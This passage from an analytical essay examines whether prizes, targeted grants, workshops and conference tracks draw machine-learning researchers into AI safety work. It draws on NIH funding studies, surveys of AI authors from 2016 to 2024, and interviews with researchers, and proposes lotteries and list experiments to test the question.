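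More research money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Among 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the prizewinning topics had no more funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed about the same afterwards. If prizes do cause growth, they probably do so by showing researchers which subjects their field values.

Small workshop awards usually reward recent work in a single discipline, and both features were associated with faster growth. Prize money mattered less, as it was associated with only 1.9% more growth in citations after Jin and colleagues controlled for a prize's other features. The prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop probably did more to attract submissions than to change the standing of safety research.

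The bigger difference between the prizes in the study and a workshop's best-paper award is fame. The prizes are all on Wikipedia's list of scientific prizes, and their winners had usually spent years on the topic. A best-paper award goes to one paper, and few people outside the workshop hear about it. The result for famous prizes is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the effect of a workshop award.

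Even that limit is small next to the growth of safety research. Suppose the 2022 workshop's prizes had raised the number of safety papers by 40% in four years, as a famous prize might in ten. Without the prizes, the census would have found about 714 safety papers at ICLR and ICML in 2026 instead of 999, which is still 15 times the 48 it found at three conferences in 2022.

### What it costs to move a scientist

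The NIH sometimes sets money aside for research on a narrow topic and invites scientists to apply for it. In these targeted calls, the NIH names the problems it wants people to work on, much as the organisers of a safety track do in their call for papers. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), the economist Kyle Myers gives treatments for opioid abuse and brain tumours in children as examples, and puts the money for each topic at roughly $2–3 million.

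Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data on funding calls on specific topics to estimate how much money it takes to change what a scientist works on. The method is like estimating how much people value a short commute from the jobs they apply for. If they apply for a distant job only when it pays much more, the extra pay shows how much they dislike the journey. Here the distance is between a call's topic and a scientist's own research. The model also accounts for scientists considering how many rivals will apply.

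According to the abstract of an earlier version, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), persuading a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting amount of about $330,000 a year. A standard deviation measures typical spread, and the abstract describes a change of this size as qualitatively small. At a guess, it might be the difference between studying brain tumours in adults and studying them in children.

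The $1 million figure should be treated as rough because the published abstract doesn't repeat it, but the conclusion is the same. Switching costs are large, and even a small change of topic takes a substantial amount of money. At $1 million a year, the money for a whole call would cover one scientist's small change of direction for two or three years. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* explains that scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work, which makes sense given these costs. Most of the money in a call must therefore go to people who needed little persuading.

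This estimate depends on a model of how scientists decide whether to apply, not on an accident like the hurricane. It would be wrong if scientists stayed away from distant topics for a reason the model leaves out. For example, a scientist may doubt that reviewers would take an outsider seriously. Her reluctance would look like a cost of switching even if she could learn the subject easily.

The dollar amount almost certainly doesn't apply to machine learning. Biomedical scientists may need new equipment, samples or animals to change topic, while a machine-learning researcher can often keep using the same models and code. Established scientists lead most of the laboratories that apply for NIH grants, whereas students write many conference papers. Moving a student from research on faster training to interpretability should cost much less than $1 million, though nobody seems to have measured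 the cost.

The incentive model's figure for the cost of learning a new field was invented, but Myers's work is the best evidence that such costs are large in practice. A safety track pays no research costs and rewards people only after they have done the work. If millions of dollars in advance mostly attract scientists from nearby subjects, a slightly better chance of acceptance will probably also attract mostly researchers from nearby subjects.

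The shift to language models is a strong reason to doubt that researchers are as hard to move as this suggests. Much of machine learning made that shift within a few years, and most of those researchers can't have needed a targeted grant. They moved because the jobs, tools and readers were moving too. Myers, by contrast, estimated the cost of drawing scientists away from work that remained just as attractive as before. A safety venue that convinced people the field was moving towards safety could have a bigger effect than its rewards alone would, but it would have to be much more prominent than a one-day workshop.

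Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued targeted calls, which may have more than offset the extra cost. If safety tracks also attracted especially good researchers, they could be worthwhile even if few researchers changed topics. The AAAI alignment track's published volumes could provide a first test of whether they do, since their authors' earlier citation records are public.

### How much carries over to safety

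The hurricane cancelled an entire conference. If NeurIPS dropped a safety workshop, most of its attendees would still be at NeurIPS and could meet and present their work there. A safety track adds even less, since its authors might have attended the conference anyway. The estimated effects on citations and co-authorship therefore probably overstate the effect of a single workshop or track, even if machine-learning researchers behave exactly like political scientists.

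| Evidence | What it measures | Relevance to a safety workshop | Relevance to a safety track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled conference: citations | Attention | Fair, because workshop papers are also unfinished, but few authors get detailed comments | Low, because the papers are already final |
| Cancelled conference: co-authors | Contacts | Fair, because participants share a subject but meet for only a day | Low, because the authors can meet at the conference without a track |
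| Clashing talks | Attention | High for talks, low for posters | High for talks, low for posters |
| Famous prizes | Growth of a topic | Low, because workshop awards are little known | Low, because a track offers publication instead of fame |
| Targeted grants | Choice of topic | Low for the cost, fair for who responds | Low for the cost, fair for who responds |

The studies of the hurricane and the clashing talks have the most convincing designs, but they measure attention and contacts rather than topic switching. The studies of prizes and grants measure the growth or choice of topics, but they rely more on assumptions and involve much bigger rewards than a workshop or track can offer. None of the studies followed a person from hearing a talk to starting a project on a new subject.

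Machine-learning conferences could fill this gap fairly easily. ICLR's 2026 workshops on agent safety and recursive self-improvement, for instance, took place at the same time. If enough attendees had marked both in a conference app, researchers could follow them as Teplitskiy and colleagues did, but look at the subjects of their later papers instead of their citations. One clash wouldn't be enough, because people who wanted to attend both would mostly go to the one they preferred, but many conferences together could provide enough clashes.

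A lottery would give a clearer answer. If more people who wrote short workshop papers qualified for ICLR's travel grants than it could fund, the conference could choose among them at random and compare what the winners and losers published over the next three years. The best people to include would be those who had never written a safety paper. Suppose 10% of them would write one without the grant and 20% with it. Detecting that difference would take about 200 people in each group, so a conference that could fund 50 a year would need four years of lotteries.

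## What researchers say about safety work and their reasons for choosing topics

Citations, grants and co-authorships show what researchers did, but learning why requires asking them. In each of four surveys since 2019, about seven in ten of the authors surveyed at the big conferences said AI safety should have more priority. In 2019, 68% said so, but the census found only nine safety papers at three conferences, so most of the people who wanted more safety research evidently weren't publishing any.

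### Surveys of conference authors

The two oldest surveys are dated, but they show that researchers supported safety work well before the papers on it appeared. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected answers from 352 authors for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 524 of them answered at least part of the survey. Both teams described safety in broad terms and asked whether it should have more priority than it had at the time.

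Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML answered nearly the same questions again in 2022. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 738 respondents for that round, and about 69% of them wanted safety to be a higher priority.

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in a journal. According to The Decoder, 70% of respondents thought research into reducing the potential risks of AI systems should be a higher priority. DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying the answer "much more" had become far more common since 2016.

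AI Impacts published the latest survey results in September 2026, but respondents had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

| When authors answered | Responses analysed | Response rate | Want more priority for safety |
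|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | – | 47% |
| September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | – | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The small increases since 2019 mean little, because different teams ran the surveys and AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023. But the steady support is surprising, because respondents were judging whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time, and safety's share of accepted papers in the census rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2024. A researcher who thought 3% was about right should have answered "more" in 2019 and "less" in 2024.

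Researchers may want much more safety research now than they did in 2019, which would be reasonable because AI systems have become much more capable. Or many of them may be answering without a clear idea of how much safety research there is.

### Who answered

A reader named lilly, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. The response rate was 10 to 15%, so this could affect the results a lot.

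Grace replies to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey would ask about risks. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders to reach people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so the questions on extinction didn't make many people quit. Grace concedes that safety researchers were probably keener to take part, but only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

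The FAQ uses that last figure to defend the survey's estimates of extinction risk, but the figure also allows a rough check on the support for safety research. Even if all of those especially interested respondents wanted safety to have more priority, support in 2023 would have been about 67% without them, instead of 70%, so they can't have produced the majority.

The people who never replied are harder to account for. If only half of them want more safety research, the true figure for 2024 is about 52%, not 72%. AI Impacts compared some groups' response rates in 2023. Women took part about two-thirds as often as the average invitee, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia 84% as often. The second group gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate probably made the sample look slightly less worried than it should have. But a non-respondent's opinion of safety research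 can't be looked up the way their university can.

Another problem is that everyone on the invitation list had recently published at a leading venue. The list therefore leaves out researchers whose safety papers keep getting rejected, unless they have also published something else, and students who left the field after their supervisors ruled out the subject. These people would know most about the career risks of safety research. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less at conferences than they used to.

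### What respondents mean by safety

Someone who wants more safety research may not want more research on misaligned AI. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% did about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. A respondent who asked for much more safety research could therefore have in mind a better way to detect fake videos, and would then have no reason to submit to AAAI's alignment track.

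Older surveys had similar results. In 2016, only 29% of respondents thought the argument for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was probably broadly correct, but 47% wanted safety to be given higher priority. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years. The top five were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. The researchers rated value alignment lower than the American public did.

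The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Support for more safety research rose by only two percentage points. It would probably have risen more if worry about extinction were the main reason for it, although many of those who became more worried may already have wanted more safety research.

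In a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended question, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with the other results, since a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something she expects to happen next year. AI Impacts, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, points out that this survey had a response rate of only 4%.

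Wording can also change answers a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 2023 survey, in which the median date for machines matching people at work differed by about 69 years depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. Opinions on research priorities may depend less on wording than dates do, but "safety" is a vague word with good connotations, and researchers might respond very differently to a question about "research on supervising systems more capable than people".

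### Interviews with researchers

Unlike a questionnaire, an interview lets researchers explain what would make them work on safety. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and added five whom others had recommended. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom, and participants were paid, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, an early release of 11 of the interviews.

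The conversations covered the alignment problem and the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off. Gates also asked whether the researchers were interested in working on alignment. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI and what people would like their colleagues to believe about it, but didn't mention AI safety. Even so, very few people replied, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

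Five to six months later, 51% of the interviewees reported that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This was before the release of ChatGPT, so the most obvious alternative explanation is ruled out. But there was no comparison group, and some interviewees may have said yes out of politeness, since they had been paid for a pleasant hour. They may also have changed their beliefs without changing what they worked on. Nobody seems to have published a check of whether the interviewees' later papers took up safety more often than those of other authors from the same conferences.

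If the 51% figure is roughly right, an hour of individual attention can change what a researcher thinks about AI risk. Few workshops offer this, because crowded poster sessions leave time only for short conversations. Organisers who want to persuade people might do better to arrange a few long conversations between newcomers and safety researchers.

Gates's work also suggests that machine-learning researchers prefer material about AI risk written for them by other machine-learning researchers. This gives conference papers an advantage over essays on safety forums, even when the argument is the same. A track or workshop could therefore help convince researchers by presenting the arguments in a familiar format, even if it didn't improve anyone's odds of publication.

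The interviews are now more than four years old. Safety papers were still rare in the main programmes in 2022, so an interviewee could reasonably have thought of alignment as a strange subject with few colleagues or readers. A researcher today would have different reasons for avoiding it, such as the number of people already working on interpretability. There is little recent evidence on whether hostile reviewers or worries about jobs deter researchers, because the large surveys of conference authors concentrate on forecasts and on what the world should do about AI.

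### People who come to safety events

Organisers could also survey the people who attend safety events, but attendees hold unusual views before the event starts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event on AI risk at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power at about 50% before hearing any speakers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher said 5%.

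According to the study, the gap is partly due to self-selection. Other possible reasons it lists are that the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, that the question had an extra qualification, and that AI had improved a lot in the two years between the surveys. A public audience also differs from a group of conference authors. Still, a tenfold difference is a reason not to attribute the views of people at a safety workshop to the workshop itself. The same applies to FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops, whose participants chose to spend extra days on the subject.

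Surveying the same people before and after an event controls for their starting opinions. But respondents may give polite answers, and the surveys can't show whether an effect lasts. If a workshop has more registrants than places, its organizers could get better evidence by assigning places by lottery, like the one suggested for travel grants, and comparing what the winners and losers later published.

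### Why support doesn't turn into papers

Part of the gap between what researchers say about safety work and what they publish is an ordinary division of labour. A specialist in protein design can sincerely hope that the field doubles its safety research and expect people with more suitable skills to do it. Safety made up about 6% of accepted papers in 2025. If papers were spread evenly among researchers, doubling that share would require one researcher in 16 to switch, or only about one in 12 of the 72% who want more safety research.

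But supporters of safety research far outnumbered safety authors in 2019, and even a small fraction of them could have produced far more than nine papers. One explanation is that many researchers would have liked to work on safety but expected reviewers to dismiss it and employers to ignore it, or had supervisors with no money for it. If so, a respected safety track could lead researchers to do work they already wanted to do.

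The other explanation is that respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety research, and few people want to be against safety. Zhang and colleagues' ratings fit this quite well. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers gave nearly all of the 13 problems in the survey an average of about 2.5. Risks from competition between the US and China were an exception, at 1.8. But rating a dozen problems as nearly "very important" doesn't show which one a researcher would spend a year on.

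The 2024 survey had similar results. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. More than twice as many people supported extra safety research as preferred a slowdown. A researcher can consistently want both fast progress and more safety research. Safety research is also easier to support than a slowdown because it doesn't require anyone to stop what they are doing.

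Opinions weaken further when acting on them would carry personal risk. In 2019, 58% of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do such work, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These answers are predictions, and the number who would actually resign is probably smaller.

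The opposition may still be sincere, since someone can honestly hold an opinion but not strongly enough to give up a job for it. Support for safety research is probably also real but mostly too weak to make researchers accept more than a small sacrifice, so both explanations can be partly right.

Researchers could find out which explanation matters more:

| Possible check | If rewards are missing | If agreement is cheap |
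|---|---|---|
| Ask which subject should shrink to make room for safety | Support stays high | Support falls sharply |
| Ask the same question about other worthy subjects, such as energy use | Safety stands out | Every subject gets similar support |
| Ask supporters why they don't work on safety | They mention reviewers, jobs or supervisors | They find other subjects more interesting |
| Follow respondents' later papers | Supporters switch more often when rewards improve | Answers predict little |

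The last check would be the most convincing, and AI Impacts is well placed to attempt it because it wrote to authors individually in October 2023, ten months before AAAI's alignment track received its first papers. With respondents' permission, it could match their answers to what they have published since. A fair comparison would be between people who answered "much more" and people in the same subfield, at the same career stage, who thought the current priority was about right. If the first group hasn't moved towards safety any faster, even as funding and venues have multiplied, it would be hard to argue that a lack of rewards was holding them back.

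Researchers asked why they don't work on safety may say "reviewers wouldn't accept it" because that sounds more respectable than "I find it dull". Survey researchers use *list experiments* for such cases. They show half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half get the same question about those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I think most AI safety research is a waste of time". Nobody has to say which statements they agree with, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. If the second group averaged 0.3 statements more, about 30% of researchers would privately hold that view, and some of them would presumably have told AI Impacts that safety deserves more priority.
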